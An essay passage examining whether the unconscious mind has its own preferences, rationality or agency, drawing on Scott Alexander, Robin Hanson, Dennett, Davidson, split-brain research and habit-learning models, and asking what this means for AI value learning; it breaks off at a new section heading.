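# Whether the unconscious mind has its own opinions, rationality and moral judgement, and what this means for AI value learning

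## The dispute and its basic terms

People often say they want one thing and go on doing another. A man may tell everyone that his wife and children matter more to him than alcohol, but keep drinking until they leave. One common explanation is that an unconscious part of his mind has its own wishes, which override his conscious ones. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over whether anything in the unconscious should be called a wish, an opinion or a judgement. The argument now also matters in practice, because researchers are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work out what people value and act on it. Such a system would have to interpret the conflict between what the drinker says and what he does.

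Philosophers use *akrasia* to mean acting against one's own judgement about what is best to do. Economists describe the same gap by distinguishing a person's stated preference, which is what they say they prefer, from their revealed preference, which is what their choices indicate they prefer. The drinker's stated preference is for his family and his revealed preference is for whiskey.

The example of the drinker comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that much talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, the habit of giving answers that other people approve of. Caplan supposes that the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family but has a good reason to hide it. He can keep drinking either way, but he gets some pity if he calls himself a fool and horrified looks if he says he likes Jack Daniels better than his children. *Akrasia as Revealed Preference* (Swift,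 2009) similarly suggests that the real preferences of people who complain of weak will may differ from the ones they claim, in which case they are lying, "definitely to others, and likely to yourself".

### The Naive Theory and the Cynic's Theory

Swift had first suggested the idea in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. The writer Scott Alexander replied there in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) and named the two positions. According to the Naive Theory, the drinker really wants to stop, but some force from his unconscious mind takes over his actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to keep drinking, and his conscious mind misleads him into thinking otherwise.

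Alexander had once found the Cynic's Theory plausible, but he changed his mind when he asked which part of the drinker prefers the whiskey. It does not seem to be the conscious part. When Alexander put off studying to browse the web, he never caught himself thinking that he liked browsing better and would fool everyone by pretending to prefer work. He had also tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which makes little sense if he was only pretending for others. Dieters, he added, do not generally eat cupcakes as soon as nobody is looking, and they feel guilty if they do.

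So the cynic has to put the preference for whiskey in the unconscious, and the two theories then describe the same events. In both, the conscious mind determines what the man says and believes about himself, while the unconscious determines what he does. Their believers can only disagree about which preference to call "real" and to sympathise with. Alexander was not surprised that the cynics who favour the unconscious preference were mostly economists, since purchases move an economy, while a philosopher interested in thought might favour the conscious one. He also noticed that the economists' term "revealed preference" favours the cynics, because it suggests that buying something uncovers a truth which the buyer's beliefs had hidden.

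The equivalence holds only if the drinker believes what he says. Caplan's drinker, as Caplan first describes him, knows what he prefers and keeps quiet about it. He has no inner conflict, so we would expect him to drop the act when he is alone. Whether most people who complain of akrasia are like him is an empirical question, and Alexander's secret efforts to stop procrastinating are modest evidence on it. Alexander conceded in a footnote that he could be lying about these efforts too, and that his point works only for readers who have had the same experience.

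Alexander also relied on the idea that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves, which he called a classic finding of evolutionary psychology. One commenter objected that it is a hypothesis, hard to test and with very little evidence behind it. That seems fair, but Alexander's argument only requires the drinker to be sincere, whatever made him so.

Another objection was that the case can be explained without dividing the mind into two parts. One commenter described a hungry rat that sees food on the far side of an electrified floor. If the rat compares only its present pains, it waits until the hunger hurts as much as the shock would, and then crosses. A cleverer rat realizes that it will have to cross eventually and goes at once, which spares it the hunger. The commenter admitted that he approached homework like the rat that waits. In this explanation, a creature with one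 set of wants gives too little weight to what comes later, and no hidden part of it wants the homework left undone.

Another commenter, pjeby, held that the drinker has a single system of preferences, which includes a preference for drinking and a preference that nobody should think he prefers it. Talking and drinking are both behaviour, and saying one thing while doing the other may be the best strategy his brain has found by trial and error. pjeby thought the "unconscious mind" was just whatever a person is not attending to at the moment, rather than a mind. This view is closer to the cynics' than to Alexander's, because it implies that the drinker gets something he really wants. But it does not include the hidden second agent that Alexander's version of the Cynic's Theory requires.

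One question is how far behaviour reveals a person's preferences. Commenters discussed Caplan's argument about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing their hands. According to one commenter, Caplan reasons that a hand-washer would stop if held at gunpoint, so the washing must be a preference and not a disease. The reply was that a man with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint, and his foot would still be broken. This reply succeeds against the gunpoint test, because changing what someone does with a large enough threat shows only that they had some control, and people can have some control over things they would gladly be rid of.

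Alexander thought the choice of theory had political consequences. He gave the example of a wealthy liberal who belongs to environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but drives a gas-guzzling SUV and is usually too lazy to sort her rubbish. A naive observer would call her an environmentalist with a weakness, while a cynical one would say she likes to look like an environmentalist. A commenter pointed out that she may not be in conflict, because her own fuel use makes no noticeable difference to the environment. She can consistently vote for a rule that binds everybody while declining to make the sacrifice alone, so a hidden wish isn't needed to explain why her actions don't match her stated views.

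### Why side with the conscious mind?

Although Alexander argued that the facts do not determine which theory is right, he chose the Naive Theory. He wrote that conscious minds are "potentially rational, informed by morality, and qualia-laden", while unconscious minds are none of these things, so their wishes need not concern anyone. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to taste whiskey.) A footnote added that where the two kinds of mind differ, the difference is usually between the goals of the person and the "goals" of the genome, or between what matters today and what mattered in the environment where humans evolved.

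The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, objected in the comments under Alexander's post. He asked why unconscious minds could not be rational, informed by morality or capable of experience, and why those features should be the ones that matter. He added that saying conscious goals belong to the person and unconscious ones to the genome assumes the answer.

Alexander replied that he had thought the point obvious, and defined his terms. His conscious self was the part of his mind that produces his verbal stream of thought and controls what he believes he would do with infinite willpower. His unconscious self was whatever stops him from always following through. He said the unconscious has no experiences by definition, because any experiences it had would make it part of the conscious mind. Hanson thought it unhelpful to make up definitions for words already in wide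 use.

In the usual sense, a mental state or process is conscious when the person is aware of it and can normally report it, and unconscious when it affects thought or behaviour without the person's awareness. Vermeule (2015), in *The New Unconscious*, quotes a similar definition, in which the "cognitive unconscious" is all the mental processes that a person does not experience but that give rise to their thoughts, choices, emotions and behaviour. She stresses that researchers who use the idea are hostile to psychoanalysis, so the term carries no commitment to Freud's theories.

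The drinker feels his craving, often acutely, and can report it, so in the usual sense the craving is conscious. He may be unaware of the process that produces it, or of how it steers him past the bar on his walk home. Alexander's definition sorts wants by whether the person would act on them with unlimited willpower. This tests whether the person endorses a want, not whether he is aware of it, and a craving can be fully conscious and wholly unwelcome. Much of the 2009 exchange confuses endorsement with awareness. An argument that unconscious processes lack experience gives no reason to discount a craving that the man feels.

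The noun "the unconscious" can also mislead because it sounds like the name of one thing with a settled outlook, which is why pjeby disliked it. It is safer as shorthand for many processes, which may have little in common except that people are unaware of them.

In Hanson's summary, Alexander thought his conscious mind was more rational, more moral and richer in experience than his unconscious, and his evidence was that his conscious mind held these opinions. Hanson asked whether he had any idea what opinions his unconscious held on the matter. Alexander answered that he expected it to have none. He responded to the charge of bias by saying that any argument can be described that way. He also thought he was more likely than a creationist to be right about evolution, and although that too was an opinion of his conscious mind, he held it for reasons. If the source of an opinion were enough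 to disqualify the reasons for it, nobody could argue for anything.

That answers part of the charge. A judge with an interest in the case may still be right, so the evidence is worth examining. But most of Alexander's evidence was failings he had noticed in his own unconscious, and one commenter replied that the conscious mind has the same failings. Another objected that a claim that one system does better than another needs evidence comparing the two, not just a list of one system's faults. Alexander's own experience is a further reason for caution. He said that he has OCD, and that his other unconscious urges seemed to him closer to the urge to close a door eighty-two times than to anything worth respecting. Someone whose unwanted urges are less absurd might begin with a different view of the unconscious.

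### Compromise instead of victory

Hanson wanted the conflicting parts of a person to find a compromise. Alexander's post at first treated him as something like a champion of the unconscious, and Hanson corrected this, saying he had never argued that the unconscious was right and the conscious mind wrong. He said he had recently urged compromise on several people at a meetup, all of whom preferred "vigilant internal war".

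Hanson's essay *Prefer Peace* argues that no side within a person is strong enough to win cleanly, so all-out war risks destroying everything, and each side can expect to get more from a deal than from a fight. He applied the same reasoning to conflicts between people. Caplan asked what made Hanson so sure that each side could expect more from a deal. The question is reasonable in the drinker's case, since some heavy drinkers find that they cannot keep a deal that allows them a little alcohol. Caplan also argued on Econlib (2009) that promoting peace would not make Hanson neutral, because it would put him in conflict with those who want total victory.

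Alexander asked whether Hanson meant that we have a moral duty to respect our unconscious preferences, as we respect another person's, or only that a compromise would bring the conscious mind some peace. *Prefer Peace* makes the second, prudential argument. It requires only that the craving be persistent enough to make fighting it a strain, and a craving can be persistent without being rational, moral or capable of feeling anything. A moral duty would require much more, because the unconscious would have to be something the drinker could owe a duty to.

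### What a machine would have to decide

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value and act on it, instead of having its makers write the values in by hand. A system that learned from the drinker's purchases would help him get whiskey, while one that learned from what he says would help him stop drinking. If a system learned from both, its designers would still have to decide how much each counts when they conflict.

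Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave safely and in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says the dominant practice in the field assumes that preferences represent those values adequately, and it disputes that assumption. Even someone who accepts the assumption has to say which of the drinker's preferences they mean. Wei Dai raised that question about a mind with two parts in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* at the end of 2009, and Alexander (2010) took the model further in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*.

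Saying that the drinker's unconscious "wants" whiskey makes several claims that need separate evidence. One is that he contains an agent other than himself, which has goals and information and chooses actions because they serve those goals. Another is that this agent prefers whiskey, meaning that it pursues whiskey across different situations and is not just drawn to an open bottle. Further questions are whether it has beliefs, such as that one more glass will do no harm, whether it reasons from them, whether it makes moral judgements, and whether it feels anything when the man refuses the glass. Evidence for one of these things does not establish the others. An infant can suffer without reasoning well, for example, and a process might solve hard problems without having any moral views.

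The dispute is also about whose wishes count, which the facts about the unconscious may not settle. Hanson's prudential case for compromise would hold even if the unconscious had no opinions or feelings. And a person could accept that the craving has every feature on Alexander's list and still think that the man who wants to keep his family should make the final decision.

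## When a part of a mind counts as an agent

Saying that the drinker's unconscious wants whiskey attributes a desire to part of a man, when we usually attribute desires to the whole man. Cognitive scientists routinely write this way, saying that a region of the brain recognises faces, that a nerve cell prefers lines at a certain angle, or that the visual system judges depth. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are true, a handy shorthand or nonsense. The drinker can disagree with his unconscious only if some of them are true in a fairly strong sense.

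### Explaining people and explaining their parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the standard vocabulary in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). A personal explanation accounts for what somebody did by citing facts about the whole person, such as that he was in pain, or that he wanted a drink and believed there was one in the cupboard. A subpersonal explanation cites what happened in his parts. Drayson recounts in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that psychologists in the 1960s were breaking abilities such as seeing depth into smaller abilities, and assigning each to a subsystem that "discriminates" or "evaluates" like a small person with limited abilities. Drayson's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a 1974 model of working memory, in which one component rehearses speech sounds, another handles images and a third coordinates them.

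Drayson stresses that Dennett was distinguishing two kinds of explanation and made no claim about what exists in the head. "He remembered his promise" and "his memory system retrieved a record of the promise" might describe the same event. Dänzer, in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), agrees and tries to make the distinction exact. A statement is personal if anybody who fully understands it can see that it is about a person's mental states or deliberate actions, and subpersonal if they can see that it is about the person's parts or inner organisation. Because the test relies only on what is obvious, philosophers who disagree about what a belief is can still sort statements in the same way. The test oddly classes "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as subpersonal, but Dänzer thinks the test is worth keeping despite this. For the drinker, the relevant subpersonal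 statements are only those that attribute something psychological to a part.

Dänzer also corrects Drayson's account of Dennett's views. In 1969 Dennett thought it misguided to say that a subsystem believes or infers, and he had changed his mind by 1978. Drayson presents him as having defended such statements from the start.

A desire can be unconscious without being "subpersonal", though the two terms are easy to confuse. Drayson points out in an encyclopedia entry that Freud still attributed desires to the person when the person could not discover them by looking inward. Similarly, English speakers say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house", mostly without knowing that there is a rule, yet the ability to order adjectives is theirs. An unconscious wish for whiskey could likewise be the drinker's own, so showing that he is unaware of it does not show that it belongs to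 somebody or something else.

The phrase "subpersonal state" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it broadly, for any state that a subpersonal theory mentions, including states that may turn out to be ordinary beliefs. Others use it narrowly, for states that are cut off from a person's reasoning, such as the early stages of vision, which turn patterns of light into edges. Drayson points out that the philosopher José Bermúdez switches between the two senses. Bermúdez argues that Jerry Fodor's computational theory of thought is a theory of subpersonal states, that subpersonal states are insulated from self-criticism, and that the theory therefore cannot explain self-criticism. The first premise is true only in the broad sense, and the second only in the narrow one. Someone could make the same mistake about the drinker by assuming that his craving, if it is called subpersonal, must be as closed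 to reasons as early vision is.

### The part-whole objection

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think much of this talk is confused. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accused their colleagues of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They were building on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we can describe only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, as seeing or being conscious. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

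1. Words like "want" and "decide" get their meaning partly from what creatures do when they want or decide. Someone who wants an apple reaches for it, asks for it, or looks disappointed when there are none left.
2. So these words make sense only when we apply them to things that can behave in such ways.
3. A brain cannot behave in such ways, and nor can a region of a brain.
4. So "his brain wants whiskey" makes no sense, and whoever says it has taken a word that belongs to the whole person and applied it to a part.

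The connection in the first step is loose, since a man can want an apple and hide that he wants it. *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024) explains that Wittgenstein thought wanting was conceptually tied to behaviour but did not entail it. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) said they aimed to clarify concepts, not to offer an empirical theory of their own. If they are right, no brain scan could justify the sentence about whiskey.

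Calling this a fallacy adds little to the argument, because we can't know in advance which words that describe a whole will also describe its parts. Water is wet and its atoms are not, but half of a red brick is as red as the whole. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) adds that although brains are parts of human bodies, it is unclear whether they are parts of persons. The argument depends entirely on its second and third steps.

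Dennett attacked these in 2007. Wittgenstein's remark covers whatever behaves like a human being, so likeness matters, and Dennett thought it a surprising discovery that parts of our brains do things very like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions. He wrote that these activities are "enough like these personal level behaviors to warrant stretching ordinary usage". He also answered the older worry that if we explain a man's decision by a little decider in his head, we still have to explain the little decider. There is no regress if each team of deciders is stupider than the one it explains, until we reach parts so simple that nobody would call them deciders.

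Dennett seems to be right about modest cases, since scientists who say that the visual system "guesses" at depth use the word to make predictions and are rarely misled by it. His defence gives much less support to the claim that the drinker contains a second agent. The likeness has to be shown for each word separately, so showing that the visual system "guesses" does not show that a part of the drinker "plans his evening". His method also explains a person through parts that are simpler than the person.

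Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, would abandon the division of the mind into personal and subpersonal levels. Rupert collects twelve features that philosophers have treated as marks of the personal level, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole organism and supplying reasons for action, but argues that such differences do not establish a separate level, just as the many differences between statues and train cars do not establish a statue level of reality. Rupert objects to philosophers dismissing awkward findings about the mind as merely subpersonal. In practice, Rupert argues, the best models of behaviour combine memories and desires with processes that nobody can introspect, without sorting them into levels.

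A model of the drinker's relapse might therefore include his memory of a promise, the smell of the bar and his learned response to that smell, and give all three the same status. This is compatible with Dänzer's distinction, which only sorts statements by their subject. But Alexander could no longer set the craving aside on the ground that it arises below the level of the person. The model doesn't give Hanson an agent to negotiate with either, since something can contribute to behaviour without being an agent.

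### Three standards for agency

Dennett's own standard for having beliefs and goals is lenient. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as rational, with goals and beliefs relevant to them. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that he sometimes extends this even to a thermostat. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes how Dennett also applies it to the brain. By this standard, a part of the drinker is an agent if we predict his behaviour better by supposing that the part has aims.

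A stricter standard requires the part to have its own goals and information, and to choose actions because they serve those goals given that information. One test is to block the usual route to a goal and see whether the part finds another. An even stricter standard requires that the part can revise its goals for reasons, as a student might give up on becoming a surgeon after learning how the long hours would affect her family.

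| Case | Useful to predict it by its goals? | Own goals, linked to own information? | Revises its goals for reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely, since the wiring is just as easy to follow | Only one reading and one response | No |
| Game-playing program | Yes | Depends on the code | No |
| Blue-shooting robot | Only in familiar surroundings | No | No |
| Habit | Only in familiar surroundings | No | No |
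| Split-brain hemisphere | Yes, in the laboratory | Probably | Little evidence |
| Alternate personality | Yes | Own goals, but perhaps shared information | Apparently |

In the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, pjeby called the unconscious "just a big dumb array of thermostats", and Alexander replied that this was what he had been trying to say. If the boiler breaks down, a thermostat does not look for another way to warm the room.

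Alexander returned to the subject in 2011 with the example of the computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization IV. He could not have worked out its next move from its code, but by assuming that it wanted to win, he could predict that it would attack an undefended city on its border, or train pikemen if he built a lot of cavalry. Whether the program also meets the stricter standard depends on how it chooses its moves, which a player cannot see. It might compare possible moves by how likely they are to lead to victory, or it might follow thousands of fixed rules that a programmer chose with victory in mind, but in either case it cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

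*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, another of Alexander's 2011 posts, describes a machine that is easier to understand. It rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at anything sufficiently blue. Alexander calls it a behaviour-executor because it carries out a program, and the goal an observer would attribute to it, ridding the world of blue things, existed only in the minds of the people who built it. If a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram for ever and ignores the projector. If we fit a lens that inverts colours, it shoots at yellow things, and it doesn't try to stop us fitting the lens.

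He then imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to its own code. The module learns about itself by watching what the robot does, decides that it is on a quest against blue, and is ashamed when the laser starts hitting yellow. When it asks for advice, Alexander jokingly has Robin Hanson tell it that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to take turns. Anyone can invent a hidden agent like this to fit any gap between what a system does and what it believes it is trying to do. Doing so explains the system's behaviour only if it also predicts what happens when circumstances change.

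One commenter said that the robot fails because its choices do not depend on how they will affect the future. Wei Dai answered with a version whose choices do. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and shoots to reduce the number of blue cells. Dai asked what this robot really wants, given that the world is not such a grid. Another commenter replied that people, unlike the robot, care about that question and have an extra ability to consider and answer it. Dai's robot has a goal linked to information but lacks this ability, which is close to the strictest of the three standards.

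Most habits resemble the original robot. A man who has moved house may drive to his old address after work, although no part of him wants to be there. If the drinker pours a glass whenever he comes home, and does it just as readily after someone has replaced the whiskey with cold tea, we have little reason to think a hidden agent in him is pursuing whiskey.

### Divided brains and alternate personalities

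The best candidates for a second agent come from patients whose corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, was cut to treat severe epilepsy. A picture flashed to the left of where such a patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually cannot speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand a chicken. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

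P.S.'s right hemisphere had apparently acted sensibly on information that his speaking hemisphere lacked. It may have had different ambitions too. When the researchers asked P.S. what job he would like, he said draughtsman, but when they asked only his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with letter tiles. This is better evidence of separate goals and information than anything Alexander's commenters offered, but P.S. was an unusual patient, since few right hemispheres can spell. Yair Pinto and colleagues found more mixed evidence in 2017. Their two split-brain patients could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view, but could not compare pictures across the two sides. Even if surgery can produce two agents, it doesn't follow that an intact brain already contained them.

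In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, a patient seems to switch between identities that have their own names, memories and plans. Alexander said that if he had the disorder, he would treat his alternate personalities as worthy of respect and cooperation. He is being consistent, because an identity that can explain what it wants, listen to an objection and change its mind appears to meet even the strictest standard. It is less certain that the identities are separate from each other. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues (2012) showed patients autobiographical details belonging to an identity they said they could not remember, and the patients' reaction times indicated that they recognised the details. One interpretation is that the patient is one person with one store of information, acting under several conceptions of who they are.

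Unlike with these patients, nobody has found a part of the drinker that can answer questions on its own behalf. Alexander was right to treat this as a factual question, and he said he would change his mind if he heard evidence of a second personality.

### Why divide a mind at all?

Some philosophers have argued that we must divide the mind to make sense of irrationality, whatever the clinical evidence. Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of this argument in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), using an example from Freud. A man in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he worries that it may stick out and hurt somebody, so he gets off and goes back to move it. He has a reason to go back, but if he also thinks that, all things considered, the trip isn't worth the trouble, he is acting against his better judgement.

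Davidson thought the man's desire to move the branch plays two roles. It is an intelligible reason for going back, and it also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best. The desire gives him a reason to ignore the principle, since he then gets what he wants, but it is no reason against the principle itself. There is no mystery when one person's mental state causes another person's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes your desire to come in and look, but it is not your reason for coming. Davidson proposed that something similar happens within one person when groups of beliefs and desires, each fairly coherent by itself, affect one another in ways that bypass reason.

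His groups can overlap, and he said explicitly that they need not be independent agents. They also need not divide into conscious and unconscious, since the man on the tram may know exactly what he is doing and why. The argument is therefore not enough to support the Naive and Cynic's theories. It supports the idea that the drinker's desire for whiskey can lead him to act against his judgement, but it doesn't require anything other than the drinker to want whiskey.

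David Pears went further in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984). Suppose the drinker knows that another glass will harm him but wishes to believe it won't. Pears suggested that a subsystem can form around this wish. It wants the rest of the man to believe that the glass is harmless, realises that his knowledge of the harm would prevent this, and so blocks the effect of that knowledge. Such a subsystem is rational by its own standards and would clearly count as an agent with goals and information.

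Jean-Paul Sartre had already objected to ideas of this kind in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), where he criticised Freud's idea of a censor that supposedly keeps unwelcome wishes out of consciousness. Sartre pointed out that patients often become evasive just as an analyst approaches the truth, and asked who is resisting. It can't be the conscious patient, who doesn't know the truth, or the repressed wish, which is trying to get out. That leaves the censor, which must recognise the wish in order to hide it, and know that it is hiding it. Sartre concluded that Freud had merely moved self-deception into the censor.

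Pears can answer part of this. His subsystem deceives the rest of the drinker without deceiving itself, so neither has to believe and disbelieve the same thing. But the subsystem must then be a competent deceiver that understands the drinker's beliefs well enough to manage them. A reply that assumes less uses Dennett's stupider parts. A spam filter blocks messages without understanding them, and someone might similarly learn to turn his attention away from any thought that has hurt before, much as he learns to keep his hand off a hot stove.

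Whether this is enough depends on how clever the evasion is. If the drinker only avoids familiar topics, such as his wife's name, a simple learned response is enough to explain it. If he also avoids new evidence whose threat can be recognised only by working out what it implies, then something in him has worked that out. That something might still be the drinker himself, who briefly has the thought and then declines to pursue it. Sartre's own view was closer to this.

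### An economic model with two agents

Economists can assume a second agent and see what follows. *An Economic Approach to the Self* (Lotz, 2013) models a person as a "dual agent" made up of a conscious and an unconscious agent, both perfectly rational and neither aware that the other exists. The unconscious agent has its own information and its own objective function (a formula that scores each action), but Lotz argues that both agents pursue the person's wellbeing. The conscious agent can plan ahead but perceives the present situation imperfectly. The unconscious agent perceives more, has almost no sense of time, and interprets the present through patterns learned in the past.

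The person chooses the action that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. In simplified notation, the result is:

action = *a* + (1 − *w*)*e* + *w*(*u* − *a*)

Here *a* is the best action given the facts, *e* is the conscious agent's random error, *u* is what the unconscious agent would do alone, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the unconscious. The drinker has three glasses tonight if the best number is zero, the unconscious agent would choose six, the weight is one half and there is no random error. Over many evenings the random errors cancel out and the influence of the unconscious remains, so an observer who knew the best action could measure it. Lotz identifies this steady bias with emotion, and with much of what makes people individuals.

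The model shows that two rational agents can jointly produce behaviour that looks irrational. It cannot show that two agents exist, because Lotz assumes from the start that the unconscious is a single rational agent. An ordinary habit that pulled the drinker towards six glasses would fit the formula equally well. An average of three glasses also fits a weight of one quarter and an unconscious agent that would choose twelve, so his drinking alone does not reveal what the supposed agent wants or how much power it has. If Lotz is right that both agents seek the drinker's wellbeing, their ultimate aims do not conflict. The bias should then shrink when the conscious agent learns what the other has noticed, and the two would not need to bargain.

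### One agent, many or none

The most common objection from commenters on Alexander's posts was to Lotz's assumption that the unconscious is a single thing. pjeby held that the unconscious is whatever a person isn't attending to. If so, its contents change from moment to moment, and the name of your second-grade teacher was probably among them until you read this sentence. Things grouped only by being outside attention need not want the same thing, any more than people outside France do. Alexander replied that attention can never reach some processes, or can reach them only with great training, and gave the regulation of body temperature as an example. This makes the contents of the unconscious more stable but doesn't give them a common purpose.

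Alexander preferred to think of the unconscious as a set of single-purpose programs, like those a bird might have for flying, navigating and choosing a mate. He no more expected it to disagree with him than he expected his kidneys to have opinions. Hanson told him that if he read more about the unconscious, he would find it far more complex and capable than he realised. Alexander granted that it was astonishingly capable, but said the same was true of honeybees.

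Discussing the bees, a commenter observed that a hive may be more intelligent than any bee in it. This is a good objection to any argument that something made of many processes can't be an agent. A company consists of many people and can still pursue a goal, and other commenters thought the conscious mind was probably a collection of modules too. If having many parts disqualified something from being an agent, the drinker would not be one either. There may not even be a definite number of minds in a person. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that a split-brain patient does not have any whole number of minds.

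It matters more whether the processes share information and adjust to one another in pursuit of a goal. The philosopher Stephen Stich, whom Drayson discusses, distinguished beliefs, which can combine with almost any other belief in reasoning, from the states of early vision and grammar, which sit in separate special-purpose systems. This distinction supports Alexander's view of such systems, but it doesn't settle to what extent the drinker's motives are connected.

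Suppose a drinker forgets his wife's birthday dinner, picks a quarrel that gives him an excuse to go out, and takes a job next door to a pub. He sincerely sees no link between these things. If each has its own trigger, he has several unrelated weaknesses. If he stops forgetting dinners once the restaurant serves whiskey, and the quarrels begin only when the job falls through, the case that something is coordinating them is stronger. That something could still be either a separate agent or the drinker himself, pursuing a goal he has not admitted to himself.

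## Preferences and urges

Something still pulls the drinker towards the whiskey, even if nothing in him coordinates his forgotten dinners and his quarrels. Alexander argued in 2011 that we should not call this pull a preference, writing that the unconscious "has tendencies and not preferences". A preference, in this sense, ranks outcomes and guides what a person does across situations. An urge is a pull towards an act. It depends on the present cue and need not aim at any outcome. If the drinker's unconscious has only urges, the cynics are wrong to say that it prefers whiskey to his family, because it doesn't rank the two.

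After a commenter objected to the labels "conscious" and "unconscious", Alexander also agreed that two terms from psychiatry would be better. A desire is ego-syntonic if the person endorses it as their own, and ego-dystonic if they experience it as foreign. The drinker's unwelcome craving is ego-dystonic.

### The cookie and the astronaut

Alexander imagines being on a diet and feeling tempted by a cookie in front of him. To test whether any part of him is trying to bring about a world in which he eats cookies, he imagines that the cookie is gone but that pressing a red button would teleport one from the shop into his stomach. He finds that he would have no urge to press it. He would not hesitate to press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies, even though he would then eat fewer of them. Finally, he thinks that if somebody took the cookie and distracted him until he forgot about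 it, he wouldn't be upset at having missed it when he remembered later.

He compares this with little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut. Timmy would press a button that made him one, but he would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he would never go to space. He would be angry if someone distracted him until he missed the deadline for astronaut school. A commenter found the same contrast in himself. He would refuse to give up his desire for peace on earth, but if he "wanted" heroin, he would gladly lose that desire and consider the problem solved.

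The red button is less informative than it seems, because it puts the cookie straight into the stomach, and someone who wants the taste of a cookie has no reason to press it. That person may still have a preference, but for a different outcome from the one Alexander described. Alexander also decides what he would do by imagining it, and the self that imagines pressing the green button is the one that wants to lose weight. If another part of him did want cookies, we would not expect this method to reveal it.

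Alexander used the tests to answer Hanson, who had recommended compromising with the unconscious. He compared this to offering a tornado conveniently placed sham villages to flatten if it leaves the real ones alone. A tornado can't accept or keep a deal, even one that seems to benefit both sides, and it doesn't want to destroy villages in the first place. This would still be true if some regularity in the weather always drove tornadoes towards towns. Alexander thought the unconscious was similar because it responds to stimuli and rewards, and the idea of a deal is neither. He expected it to go on seeking reward exactly as before, whatever the deal.

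He did not conclude that people should suppress every urge. Putting out every small wildfire leaves more fuel for a large one, so fire services now let some fires burn because they understand how fires spread. A dieter might likewise allow himself a cookie on Sundays because he understands how his urges work, not out of fairness to them. This view keeps much of Hanson's practical advice but rejects his description of it. One commenter insisted that bargaining with himself had worked where other methods had failed, though he admitted that he had sometimes broken the deal without consequences.

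### Making the reward worthless

The red button supplies an outcome without the usual act. Psychologists use a laboratory test called outcome devaluation to do the reverse, leaving the act available but making its outcome worthless. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and either let it eat pellets until it is full or make it feel sick after eating them. When the rat returns to the lever, they count its presses but give it no pellets, so that it can't learn from pressing that the pellets are no longer worth having. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued reward than for one they still like. After long training they keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

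A common explanation is that the brain can choose actions in two ways. In the habitual way, according to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, it stores the average reward of each action, as if in a look-up table. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains how experience changes a stored, or "cached", value: the new value is the old one plus a fraction of the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In symbols:

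Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here *Q* is the stored value of the act, *r* is the reward just received, and *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose that pouring a whiskey has a stored value of 1, *α* is 0.1, and whiskey suddenly becomes worthless, so the reward falls to 0. Before the next glass the stored value is still 1, because it contains no record of what the reward was or why it was good. It falls to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9 after one glass and 0.81 after two, and it takes seven glasses to fall below 0.5.

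A planner instead uses a model of what each act leads to and looks up what that outcome is worth now. If pouring a glass certainly leads to whiskey, and whiskey is now worth 0, then pouring is worth 1 × 0 = 0, and the planner stops pouring without having to taste the whiskey. Planning takes more computation, so an animal might benefit from having both methods.

Cached values would explain how Alexander's urges arise. Reaching for a cookie has often been rewarding, so seeing one brings up a high stored value. Pressing a red button has never been rewarding, so it has no stored value and creates no urge. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* gives the example of a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease. His stored values haven't changed with his goals, so he may find it particularly hard to resist smoking when he sees the cigarette packet.

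### Do people form such habits?

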